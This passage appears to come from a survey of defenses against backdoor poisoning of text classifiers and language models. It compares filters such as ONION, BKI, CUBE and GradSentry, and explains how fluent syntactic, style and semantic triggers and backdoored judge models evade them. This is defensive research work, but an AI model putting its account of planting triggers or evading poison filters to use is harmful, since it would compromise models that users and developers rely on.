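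The filter did worse at higher poison rates here, which seems to contradict the lemma. This is probably because a filter can find most of the poison and still leave enough for the attack to work. For example, if 1% poison gives a 100% success rate, a filter that catches 90% of the poison in a dataset with 10% poison leaves about 1%, which is still enough. The share of poison a filter found correlated only weakly with whether it stopped the attack (rank correlation 0.31), while the share of the remaining data that was clean correlated much more strongly (0.76). The amount of poison left also helps explain why the adaptive trigger, the hardest to detect in the 2023 tests, was the easiest to disable here, since Le and colleagues suggest that it needs more surviving examples to work.

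The number of singular vectors used in the score mattered most at low poison rates. At 1%, attacks still succeeded 98% of the time on average with one to three vectors, and 11% of the time with ten or more. A small amount of poison adds little variance, so its direction is unlikely to be among the first few vectors, and a score that uses more vectors is more likely to include it. Le and colleagues recommend fewer vectors at higher rates, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5%, attacks succeeded 76% of the time on average with one to three vectors and 82% with ten or more, with margins of error of more than ten points. At 10%, the averages were almost equal.

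No setting worked everywhere, and choosing a good one requires a good guess at the poison rate. Le and colleagues also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poison rate of 1%. Raising the number of vectors from 10 to 50 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 12.5% and the varying attack's from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger succeeded every time with both settings, although the filter had stopped it completely at this poison rate on the older models.

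## Removing words that make a text less fluent

The filters in the previous section need a network that has already trained on the poison. Text allows a simpler test, because many backdoor attacks on text classifiers insert a trigger word unrelated to the sentence around it, and any language model will give such a word a very low probability.

### Perplexity

A language model such as GPT-2 goes through a text from left to right and assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. If $P$ is the product of these probabilities, the perplexity of a text with $n$ words is

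$$\text{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}.$$

Suppose the four words of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is $256^{1/4} = 4$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Inserting a nonsense word with a probability of 1/131,072 raises the perplexity to 32 if the other probabilities stay the same. An ordinary word with a probability of 1/16 would raise it only to 5.3.

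The effect shrinks as the text gets longer. The same nonsense word raises the perplexity of a 100-word text from 4 to just 4.4. Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it, so figures from different models aren't comparable.

### Deleting one word at a time

The best-known defense of this kind comes from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*. It deletes each word of a sentence in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls:

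$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Here $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence under GPT-2, and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. In the example above, the nonsense word scores $32 - 4 = 28$. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold. The defender sets this threshold on clean validation text, as low as possible without hurting the classifier's accuracy.

One of the paper's examples is a movie review with the trigger "mn": "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition." Deleting "mn" lowers the perplexity by 148.78, so ONION removes it and the classifier receives the original sentence. In another poisoned review, deleting the trigger "mb" lowers the perplexity by 86.88, but deleting "soccer" from a clean review lowers it by 86.90, so any threshold low enough to remove that trigger also removes "soccer".

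ONION was designed to clean inputs at test time, so the model keeps its backdoor but the trigger doesn't reach it. This helps someone who has downloaded a model and can't inspect its training data. Cleaning test inputs isn't strictly data sanitization, but the researchers also tried ONION on training data.

### What ONION stopped

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on datasets of movie reviews (SST-2), possibly offensive tweets (OffensEval) and news items on four topics (AG News). The classifiers they attacked were a BiLSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions, and BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. They tested BERT both directly after the attack and after further training on clean data.

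Four of the five attacks inserted words, and the fifth inserted a fixed sentence. On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. The table shows how many points the success rate fell for BERT without further training. Before the defense, every attack in the table succeeded at least 93% of the time.

| Inserted trigger | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
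|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 60 | 47 | 48 |
| Medium-frequency words | 67 | 77 | 87 |
| Common words | 55 | 76 | 87 |
| Fixed sentence | 24 | 41 | 63 |

ONION usually did better against more common trigger words than against rare ones, even though rare words should be the easiest to find. This may be because a single rare word that ONION misses is enough to activate the backdoor, whereas a model can't rely as heavily on a word that also appears in many clean texts.

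A closer look at the rare-word attack on SST-2 supports the first half of this explanation. ONION missed about a quarter of the trigger words, and the attack succeeded every time the trigger survived. When ONION removed the trigger, the attack succeeded 18% of the time. (This breakdown implies an overall fall of 62 points, slightly more than the 60 in the main results.)

The threshold was part of the problem. Setting it to zero, as a defender without validation text might do, increased the fall in attack success from 60 points to 84 and lowered clean accuracy by one more point. Over all the SST-2 attacks, the average fall rose from 44 points to 58. The threshold was tuned mainly to protect accuracy, and a defender more worried about backdoors could reasonably choose a lower one.

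ONION can also reduce clean accuracy by more than one point. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala et al., 2021) tested it against medium-frequency words, and the classifiers' scores on clean text fell by four to six points, even with a tuned threshold. ONION was also slow, because GPT-2 has to score a new version of the text for every word. It took 20 seconds to process one long movie review, so cleaning the paper's training set of 42,500 reviews would take about ten days.

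### Inserted sentences

Lowering the threshold did not help against the inserted sentence on SST-2. The success rate fell by the same 24 points, so the attack still worked about three times out of four. ONION deletes one word at a time, and deleting a word from a grammatical sentence usually makes it less fluent. *RAP* (2021) gives a similar explanation, that inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity ONION relies on.

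Jin, Wang and Shang (2022), in *WeDef*, chose trigger sentences with low perplexity and found an even larger gap. The table shows attack success rates on BERT after each defense:

| Trigger | Defense | IMDb | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | ONION | 25% | 28% | 5% |
| Words | BFClass | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| Sentences | ONION | 99% | 84% | 98% |
| Sentences | BFClass | 100% | 100% | 100% |

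They also found that fluent trigger sentences, with an average perplexity of 4, worked as well as garbled ones, with an average above 10,000. The backdoor depends on the trigger being a reliable sign of the attacker's label, and a fluent sentence can be just as reliable as a garbled one.

WeDef, their own defense, checks labels instead of fluency. It trains a classifier from a few seed words per class, without using the untrusted labels, and looks for texts whose labels differ from the classifier's predictions. The better of its two versions reduced the success rate of the sentence attacks to between 5% and 20%, about the same as for models trained on clean data. WeDef doesn't work when the poisoned texts have correct labels.

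Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION also works poorly against triggers that don't insert anything, such as sentence structures. More recent results vary. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports attack success rates after ONION from under 2% to 100%, depending on the attack and the model.

### Cleaning the training set

Before ONION, Chen and Dai (2020) proposed BKI, a filter for training data, in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*. BKI looks for words that strongly affect the classifier, whether or not they sound natural.

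BKI starts with an LSTM trained on the untrusted data. An LSTM updates a vector called the hidden state after every word, and the final state determines its answer. If $h_i$ is the state after word $i$, $h_m$ the final state, and $h_m^{(-i)}$ the final state when word $i$ is missing, the word's score is

$$f(w_i) = \|h_i-h_{i-1}\|_\infty + \|h_m-h_m^{(-i)}\|_\infty.$$

Each term is the largest change in any coordinate of the vector. BKI keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. It then ranks each keyword $k$ within each class $c$ by

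$$g(k,c) = \overline{f(k)}\cdot \log_{10} N \cdot \log_{10}\frac{(0.1\,n)^2}{N},$$

where $\overline{f(k)}$ is the keyword's average score, $N$ is the number of texts in the class that have it as a keyword, and $n$ is the size of the training set. The logarithms favor words that are keywords in many texts, but not in too many. With 25,000 reviews, a word that is a keyword in only one review gets a weight of 0, one that is a keyword in five gets 4.3, and one that is a keyword in 500 gets 11.1. A trigger in 500 poisoned reviews therefore stands out from a word that had a large effect once or twice. BKI takes the top-ranked keyword, discards every text that has it among its five keywords, and retrains the classifier.

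Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences on each of four datasets, with poison rates of 2% to 4%. BKI removed at least 91% of the poison in all 24 cases, and at least 90% of the texts it discarded were poisoned. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, down from more than 90%. The triggers were ordinary English sentences, such as "time flies like an arrow", so this result is better than ONION's on inserted sentences. But every poisoned text in each case contained the same sentence, and BKI assumes there is only one backdoor. On clean datasets it discarded between 1% and 7% of the texts, and accuracy fell by up to three points.

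BKI did much worse when Qi and colleagues tested it on SST-2. The published version of their paper compares it with ONION applied to test inputs. BKI lowered attack success by 16 points on average and ONION by 44, but the two defenses were doing different jobs. An earlier version of the paper has a fairer comparison, in which ONION removed outlier words from the training texts before the classifier learned from them. The table shows how many points the success rate fell on BERT:

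| Inserted trigger | BKI on training texts | ONION on training texts | ONION on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 21 | 87 | 60 |
| Medium-frequency words | 15 | 80 | 67 |
| Common words | 26 | 77 | 55 |
| Fixed sentence | 14 | 3 | 24 |

ONION worked better against inserted trigger words when applied to training data than to test inputs. A few triggers left in the training set may do no harm, but at test time each missed trigger can let an attack succeed. Cleaning the training texts also lowered BERT's accuracy by less than half a point.

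Cleaning the training texts with ONION barely helped when the trigger was an inserted sentence. ONION removes words but keeps the text and its false label. Qi and colleagues explain that it rarely removes every word of the sentence, so the classifier learns the leftover words as the trigger. Discarding the whole text, as BKI does, would avoid this.

It isn't clear why BKI did so badly here. BKI searches for only one trigger word, which may explain its poor results on the word attacks, where different poisoned reviews contained different trigger words. It doesn't explain the poor result on the fixed sentence, which was the kind of attack BKI was built for. BKI may suit BERT less well because BERT has no hidden state that changes word by word, but BKI lowered the sentence attack's success by only 13 points on the BiLSTM too. Another possible reason is that the SST-2 reviews are much shorter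 than most of the texts Chen and Dai used.

### Using words on both sides

GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it. A masked language model such as BERT can hide a word and predict it from both sides. Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, use this to replace ONION's perplexity with a score that adds up the log probability of every word given all the others:

$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

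Their method deletes each word in turn, scores the shortened text, and removes the word if that score is unusually far from the average score across all deletions. They tested it on rare-word triggers in BERT classifiers. Both figures in the table are drops in percentage points, so a good defense has a large first figure and a small second one.

| Dataset | ONION: attack success / clean accuracy | MSDT: attack success / clean accuracy |
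|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84 / 1.9 | 80 / 0.0 |
| AG News | 48 / 0.4 | 78 / 11.3 |
| DBpedia | 42 / 1.0 | 84 / 1.3 |

MSDT looks clearly better only on DBpedia. On AG News, it lost 11 points of accuracy, which few users would accept. The comparison there may also be unfair to ONION. Roh and colleagues say that they set ONION's threshold to zero on every dataset, but the AG News figures are the same as those Qi and colleagues got with a tuned threshold. A lower threshold might have stopped more attacks.

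BFClass uses a different pretrained model, ELECTRA, which was trained to detect words that another model had replaced. ELECTRA picks out the most suspicious word in every training text. Most of these words are harmless, so BFClass keeps as possible triggers only those that ELECTRA picks unusually often in texts with the same label. In the IMDb reviews, for example, ELECTRA picked the trigger "director" in 393 texts with one label, above the cutoff of 282 for a word that common. The corresponding count for "the" was 713, below its cutoff of 3,679.

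BFClass then discards the texts in which a confirmed trigger was the most suspicious word. If a text contains the trigger but ELECTRA rated another word more suspicious, BFClass deletes the trigger and checks whether the backdoored classifier's prediction changes. If it does, BFClass discards that text too.

This procedure found all the trigger words in three datasets without flagging any harmless ones. It removed 95% to 97% of the poisoned texts, and about 95% or more of the texts it discarded were poisoned. It took 26 minutes on the IMDb reviews. It was much more precise than ONION because it combined evidence from the whole training set, whereas ONION judges each sentence alone. However, it searches for single words, so it did nothing against the sentence triggers in the WeDef tests.

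*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) also uses the training set to list likely trigger words, based on how much each word contributes to the classifier's prediction. It then masks those words in new inputs instead of discarding training texts.

### Perplexity of whole documents

Builders of large training sets can also compute one perplexity score for each document and discard those with the highest scores to remove garbled text, keyword lists and other junk. This takes much less computation than ONION, which needs a separate score for every word. It is also much less sensitive, because perplexity varies between documents for many harmless reasons, while ONION compares a text with nearly identical versions of itself, so any difference in perplexity comes from one word.

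In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 445 movie reviews with rare-word triggers from the data released with ONION, and ran them and the clean originals through a series of filters. The poisoned reviews' survival rate was only 3.4 percentage points lower, and the perplexity filter accounted for the whole difference. The researchers also reproduced three public pipelines for web text, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, none of which uses a perplexity filter. These pipelines removed no more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones.

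Looking for changes within a document can make the score more sensitive. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text in two and compares the perplexities of the halves, since a clumsy insertion often affects only one of them. The method also checks the higher of the two perplexities. It protects documents that a model looks up when answering questions, not training data.

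Some recent poison is more fluent than clean text. Zhang and colleagues collected text from Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed faulty material to AI companies' crawlers, and found a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. In a sample they checked by hand, 70% of the texts contained a false claim, broken logic or a similar defect. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) likewise found an average perplexity of 7.8 for answers written to make a model biased, compared with 14.1 for harmless answers.

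A filter that removes high-perplexity text can do worse than removing text at random. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of step-by-step reasoning, and a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also discarded 18% of the clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) puts the poison in training data offered as a way to improve benchmark scores. With a threshold that could discard up to 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while discarding 5% of all examples at random would have caught about 5%.

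Some evidence suggests that filters can catch poison when the attacker doesn't try to make it look natural. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes such poison for pretraining data, and a standard quality classifier rated every example as low quality. It also suggests a perplexity filter, because the poison had an average perplexity of 8.6 under a Llama model. That number is hard to interpret without the perplexity of ordinary pretraining text under the same model.

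A defender could reverse the filter and discard the most predictable examples. In the benchmark study, a model that had trained on the poison for two passes predicted the poisoned answers more easily than almost all the clean ones, so a reversed ranking would have separated the two nearly perfectly. But the defender would need to know what kind of poison to expect, because a reversed filter would keep texts with nonsense words and discard some of the most fluent clean writing.

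## How the filters performed against triggers of syntax, style and meaning

ONION catches most inserted nonsense words but usually misses an inserted sentence. It has even less to find when an attacker rewrites a whole text in a certain syntax or style, or uses texts about a certain subject, because no single word looks out of place. However, a model that learns the backdoor has to distinguish these texts from clean ones, so filters that examine its representations or gradients may still find them.

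### Three kinds of fluent trigger

A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used sentences made of a subordinate clause, a comma and then a main clause. In their example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." If enough training sentences with this structure carry the attacker's label, a classifier learns to give that label to any sentence that has it. The attack succeeded almost every time on movie reviews, offensive tweets and news items.

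Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set in their syntactic attack, or 30% when the victim later trained the model further on clean data. They chose these rates to maximize the attack's success while losing less than two points of accuracy, so smaller amounts might also work. Counting sentence structures would probably reveal that a fifth of the dataset shared an unusual one, but none of the filters described so far does that. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) test their defenses on the same structure, so much of the evidence on syntactic triggers concerns a single pattern.

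A style trigger is a way of writing, such as the style of the Bible or poetry. Several of the same researchers introduced the standard version in *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021). The whole text is rewritten in the chosen style and is meant to keep its meaning. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time and strongly resists ONION.

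A semantic trigger depends on what a text is about. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) tested a surname as the trigger. The researchers poisoned 0.2% of the training data for models that translate English into German or Czech, to make them add a particular insult when translating any sentence containing the name. On 1,000 real tweets that already contained the name, the attack succeeded 94% of the time in German and 91% in Czech. The quality of ordinary translations hardly changed.

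The people who wrote those tweets set off the backdoor without knowing about it. This is much less likely with a style trigger, since few people write in a biblical style unintentionally. In earlier work, Wallace and colleagues (2021) made a German-to-English system translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". Wan and colleagues (2023) showed that poisoning a small share of instruction data can make a language model misbehave in a targeted way.

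A surname is still a fixed string, though. BKI and BFClass combine evidence about words from the whole training set, so in principle they could find a name that always appears with the same label. A subject that people can mention in many different words would be much harder to find this way.

### What rewriting does to perplexity

In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) measured how four kinds of trigger change the movie reviews in SST-2. In the last column, a higher score means that the changed review is closer in meaning to the original.

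| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | +413 | +0.7 | 93 |
| Fixed sentence | −142 | 0.0 | 84 |
| Sentence structure | −167 | +0.7 | 66 |
| Style | +228 | −2.6 | 59 |

The syntactic rewrites were more fluent than the originals, so a filter that discards the least fluent texts would tend to remove clean reviews first. Average perplexity could fall by 167 only because the clean reviews had a high average.

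The style rewrites raised perplexity more than half as much as rare words did, even though they contained fewer grammar errors than the original texts. A filter that scores whole texts might therefore flag some of them. ONION is less likely to, because deleting one word still leaves the text in biblical English.

Both kinds of rewriting also changed the meaning of the text much more than inserted words did, which makes attack success harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues point out that a model may change its answer because the meaning changed, not because of the trigger. Running the rewritten texts through a model without a backdoor would show how often this happens.

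### ONION on fluent triggers

Qi and colleagues report that their syntactic attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against a defense that cut the success rate of inserted triggers to about 50%.

ONION did even worse with the surname, finding between 0% and 3.9% of the triggers in the translation and summarization data, depending on the dataset and the threshold. Chen and colleagues call these figures recall, but the totals they divide by change with the threshold when they should stay fixed, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The overall result is probably right, since they also say that ONION missed far more triggers than it found.

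*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ONION with three training-data filters on a model that writes free text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on four sets of factual questions and answers. Each set had 3,401 or 5,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. Three attacks inserted words or a sentence, and a fourth rewrote the text in the style of the Bible. In every attack, the backdoored model was meant to add an invitation to click on a malicious link.

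The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when ONION cleaned the inputs to the finished model:

| Trigger | No defense (all four sets) | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 85–99% | 6% | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Fixed sentence | 50–99% | 1% | 91% | 97% | 83% |
| Different words in two parts of the input | 91–96% | 1% | 18% | 93% | 53% |
| Bible style | 99% or more | 93% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

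The style trigger survived on all four datasets, but its fluency is only part of the reason. On three of them, ONION also failed to stop rare words, which it was designed to remove. Only on WebQA did it stop all the inserted triggers and miss the style trigger, so that dataset gives the clearest evidence that fluency made the difference. ONION may have failed on CoQA and NQ because they include a passage with each question, and an odd word is harder to detect in a long text. That doesn't explain its failure on FreebaseQA, whose trivia questions have no passage.

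ONION also lowered the share of correct answers by 8 to 25 points, probably because a question may no longer make sense after losing a word. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar loss on Wikipedia comments. Against a trigger made of several words, ONION lowered attack success from 99% to 68% and clean accuracy from 82% to 69%. They suspect that ONION failed to remove the words because they weren't rare. Replacing 30% of the words in each comment with synonyms worked better, lowering attack success to 27% and clean accuracy to 80%. However, synonyms don't change the structure of a sentence, so this would probably do little against a syntactic trigger.

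### Clustering the training set

Cui and colleagues propose CUBE, a filter that clusters texts by their representations in a language model instead of measuring their fluency. It trains a small model on the untrusted data, records the model's representation of every text, and compresses these representations into fewer dimensions. It then runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Unlike the k-means step in activation clustering, HDBSCAN can find any number of groups and leave stray points out of all of them. CUBE discards the texts outside the main group as poison.

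This could work on a fluent trigger because it doesn't require poisoned texts to share any words. If the model has learned to associate biblical English with "positive", it has to represent that style somehow, and texts written in it may end up close together.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, CUBE found all the poison in the four style tests and at least 98% of it in the other twelve. None of the attacks succeeded against models fine-tuned on the remaining data. However, CUBE also discarded a lot of clean data. The recall and F1 scores imply that, with a style trigger, it removed 20% of the clean examples in WebQA, 34% in FreebaseQA, 44% in CoQA and 42% in NQ. Accuracy fell by only two to five points, so the remaining examples were mostly enough to learn the task.

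Most of this loss has little to do with the trigger. When Zhao and colleagues ran CUBE on the same datasets without any poison, it discarded 21%, 34% and 43% of the first three, almost the same shares as before. These datasets evidently contain groups of similar clean examples, perhaps because people ask about different subjects, and CUBE removes some of them as poison. The exception is NQ, where CUBE discarded only 9% of the clean examples when the dataset was unpoisoned or the trigger was rare words or a fixed sentence, but 42% when the trigger was a style.

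*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) found the same weakness with another model, Vicuna-7B. On WebQA, CUBE's clusters had negative silhouette scores, meaning that examples were on average closer to another cluster than to their own. Many of the examples CUBE marked as poison were clean.

CUBE's performance also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. Zhao and colleagues tried poison rates from 1% to 90% and found that CUBE's average F1 score was no higher than 50% when the rate was above 50%. This is unsurprising, since the main group then consists of poison. Few defenders will face a dataset that is mostly poison, so very low rates are a more realistic problem. A handful of poisoned texts may not form a dense group, and CUBE was well behind the best filter in the comparison at rates of 5% or less.

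### Distances inside a poisoned classifier

Further evidence that representations can reveal what perplexity misses comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*. They checked inputs to a finished classifier, not training data, and their method needs a small set of trusted examples. For each layer $i$ of the network, it measures how far the representation $f_i(x)$ lies from the nearest class center $c_i^j$:

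$$M_i(x) = \min_j\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how clean texts spread around their class centers in that layer, and dividing by it rescales the distances much as whitening does in SPECTRE. The method then puts the distances from all layers on a common scale and uses the largest as the text's score.

Chen, Yang and colleagues set the thresholds so that each method would wrongly reject about 5% of clean texts. When the trigger was an ordinary sentence inserted into the text, ONION missed 100% of the triggered inputs on SST-2, 81% on IMDB and 100% on a set of tweets. The distance method missed at most 0.3% on each dataset.

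Detection depends heavily on which layer the defender examines. In one BERT model with a sentence trigger, a random triggered text lay further from the clean data than a random clean text 99.9% of the time in the tenth layer, but only 75% of the time in the twelfth and last layer. The method was also less reliable on DeBERTa, a newer model, where it missed 45% of the inserted sentences.

The main tests included no syntax or style triggers, so they provide only indirect evidence that filtering on representations works against fluent text. An inserted sentence reads naturally, but it is the same sentence every time, which may make it easier for a network to detect than a style.

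### Scoring each example by its gradient

Two filters in Zhao and colleagues' comparison use gradients. The first, GraCeFul, comes from the 2024 paper that examined CUBE on Vicuna-7B. GraCeFul computes each training example's gradient, compresses the gradients and groups the examples by similarity. Like CUBE, it compares examples with each other, but by how they would change the model rather than how the model represents them.

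GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues' own filter, scores each example without comparing it with others. The score comes from the model's last layer, a matrix $W$ that turns a hidden vector into one number for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to $W$ is a matrix $G$ of the same shape, which describes how training on that example would change the layer.

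Singular value decomposition breaks $G$ into separate directions of change and gives the strength $\sigma_j$ of each. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest and converts them into shares, $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$. (To save time, it does this on a small part of the matrix.) The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

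The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four directions, shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 would score 0.51, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.92.

Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. They argue that a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, so its gradient points in a few main directions, while a poisoned example has to preserve normal behavior and also connect the trigger with the attacker's output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. GradSentry looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and puts the threshold in the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

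GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and no attack succeeded after filtering. GraCeFul missed some poison, including 35 of the 340 style examples in WebQA, but the attacks then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. The clearest differences between the filters are in how much clean data they discarded:

| Dataset | CUBE, style trigger | CUBE, no poison | GraCeFul, style trigger | GraCeFul, no poison | GradSentry, style trigger | GradSentry, no poison |
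|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20% | 21% | 0% | 48% | 9% | 11% |
| FreebaseQA | 34% | 34% | 0% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| CoQA | 44% | 43% | 0% | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| NQ | 42% | 9% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

GraCeFul was the most precise of the three filters when the data contained style poison. It discarded no clean examples, and the poison it missed did no harm. But it discarded almost half of WebQA when the dataset contained no poison. A defender usually doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned, so GradSentry is the safer choice.

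In these results, fluent triggers evade perplexity filters much more reliably than they evade filters based on representations or gradients. With the style trigger in WebQA, the attack succeeded 93% of the time after filtering with ONION and never after filtering with any of the other three methods.

### One output for every attack

All the attacks in this comparison taught the model to produce the same text, an invitation to click on a link. The gradient filters use the answer as well as the question, so they may have detected the poison from its answers even when the trigger blended in well. ONION could not do this because it examined only the inputs.

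The formula for the gradient makes this a serious possibility. For a text whose loss covers $T$ tokens, Zhao and colleagues write it as

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $q_t$ contains the model's predicted probabilities for token $t$, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token, and $h_t$ is the hidden vector. Each term in the sum contributes one direction at most, so $G$ has no more than $T$ directions. The entropy score therefore can't exceed $\log T/\log 16$ when $T$ is 16 or less. That gives a maximum of 0.5 for four tokens and 0.75 for eight.

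GradSentry may partly be measuring the length of the answer. Answers to factual questions are often only a few tokens long. If the loss covers only the answer, as it commonly does in this kind of fine-tuning, a short clean answer can't get a high score, whatever the question. On FreebaseQA, the best threshold was about 0.76, which no answer of eight tokens or fewer can reach. The malicious invitation adds several words and a web address to every poisoned example, which raises the maximum score it can get.

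Zhao and colleagues partly acknowledge the role of the output. They tested an attacker who knows how the filter works and tries to hide the poison by adding harmless sentences to the input and keeping more of the correct answer. GradSentry still caught all the poison. Their main explanation is that the malicious ending dominates the gradient, so changes to the input can't hide it. This helps a defender who expects this kind of attack, but a much simpler filter that counted repeated phrases in the answers would also have noticed the same link in 10% of them.

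A harder test would use a trigger whose output looks ordinary, such as a slightly more favorable answer whenever a question mentions a certain company. The poisoned answers could then be as short and varied as the clean ones. Zhao and colleagues tested no semantic triggers, so their results don't show how well the gradient score would work there. They also say that an attacker who directly optimized the poison for a low entropy score might do better than the one they tested.

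### Filters on models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker backdoors the grading model so that it gives top marks to any answer containing the trigger. The poisoned output is a score that also appears on many clean examples, so it is far less conspicuous than a malicious link.

The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 10% of its training data poisoned. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker chose which examples to poison and changed their scores. The judge then gave five out of five to 94% of answers with a rare word, 63% of answers in the trigger style and 88% of answers with the trigger sentence structure. Before the poisoning, it had given that score to at most 5% of the same answers.

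Fluent triggers did not work in every task, however, and a trigger that is hard to filter out can also be hard for the model to learn. When the judge had to choose the better of two answers, it chose the one with the rare word 95% of the time, but the one with the style trigger only 10% of the time and the syntactic trigger 6%. A judge without a backdoor chose the same answers 21% of the time.

Tong and colleagues tested three detectors on answers submitted to the poisoned scoring judge. These were checks at test time, so they don't show how well the same methods would clean a training set. The third detector asked a larger language model whether the judge's written explanation matched its score. The table shows how many answers each one flagged:

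| Detector | Rare word | Style | Sentence structure | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 94% | 81% | 79% | 81–83% |
| BKI | 0% | 0% | 53% | 20% |
| Explanation check | 26% | 66% | 43% | 78% |

ONION flagged about four in five clean answers, so its high detection rates for the fluent triggers mean very little. Long texts make false alarms likely, because ONION flags a text if one word crosses the threshold. If 1% of harmless words crossed it, a 19-word movie review would have a 17% chance of a false alarm, and a 200-word answer would have an 87% chance. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would be very unlikely to help ONION tell the fluent triggers from clean answers, since ONION flagged the triggers no more often.

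BKI missed every rare word, which should be its easiest case, but flagged just over half of the answers with the syntactic trigger. This may be because sentences with that structure tend to begin with words like "when" or "if", which BKI could pick up instead of the structure itself. If so, a filter that looks for words can sometimes find a syntactic trigger.

The explanation check did worse than chance, flagging clean answers more often than triggered ones.

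Defenders also have fewer options against style triggers when the language model is used as a judge. Tong and colleagues point out that people use language models as judges partly because they can assess style, so paraphrasing every answer before grading would remove some of what the judge is supposed to assess. False alarms can penalize honest authors. A filter that removes a whole style from the training set also removes the clean examples of it, and the model may then grade that style less well.

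*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes a defense called REACT, which keeps the poisoned examples in the training data and adds new ones in the same style but with labels other than the attacker's. The style then no longer predicts the attacker's label. The defender does not have to separate poisoned texts from clean ones, but must first identify which style is the trigger.

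## Why a natural-sounding trigger need not be an outlier

No filter can measure directly whether someone planted an example. Each one measures something else and works only if poison makes that quantity abnormal. Yang and colleagues, who designed the EPIC filter, point out that sphere, spectral and clustering filters all assume that poison lies far from clean data, either in the inputs or in a network's features. Other filters look for a loss of accuracy or fluency. The table shows how a fluent trigger affects each quantity:

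| Filter | What must be abnormal | What a fluent trigger does to it |
|---|---|---|
| RONI | Accuracy on validation data, which must drop when the example joins the training set | Almost nothing, unless the validation data contains the trigger with correct labels |
| Sphere and slab | Distance from the class center | Adds little, because the words are ordinary (a false label may add more) |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE, CUBE | The network's representations, where poison must form a separate group | Often leaves a separate group, because the network has to recognize the trigger |
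| BKI, BFClass | One word, which must affect the classifier strongly or go with one label unusually often | Little if the trigger is a style or a broad subject, but a name can stand out |
| ONION, document perplexity | The text or one of its words, which must be hard to predict | Little, and it can even make the text easier to predict |
| GraCeFul, GradSentry | The way the example would change the model | Nothing directly, since the attacker's chosen output matters too |

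Only the filters in the fifth row measure fluency. A fluent trigger also gets past RONI, but so does a nonsense word.

### Two poisoned reviews

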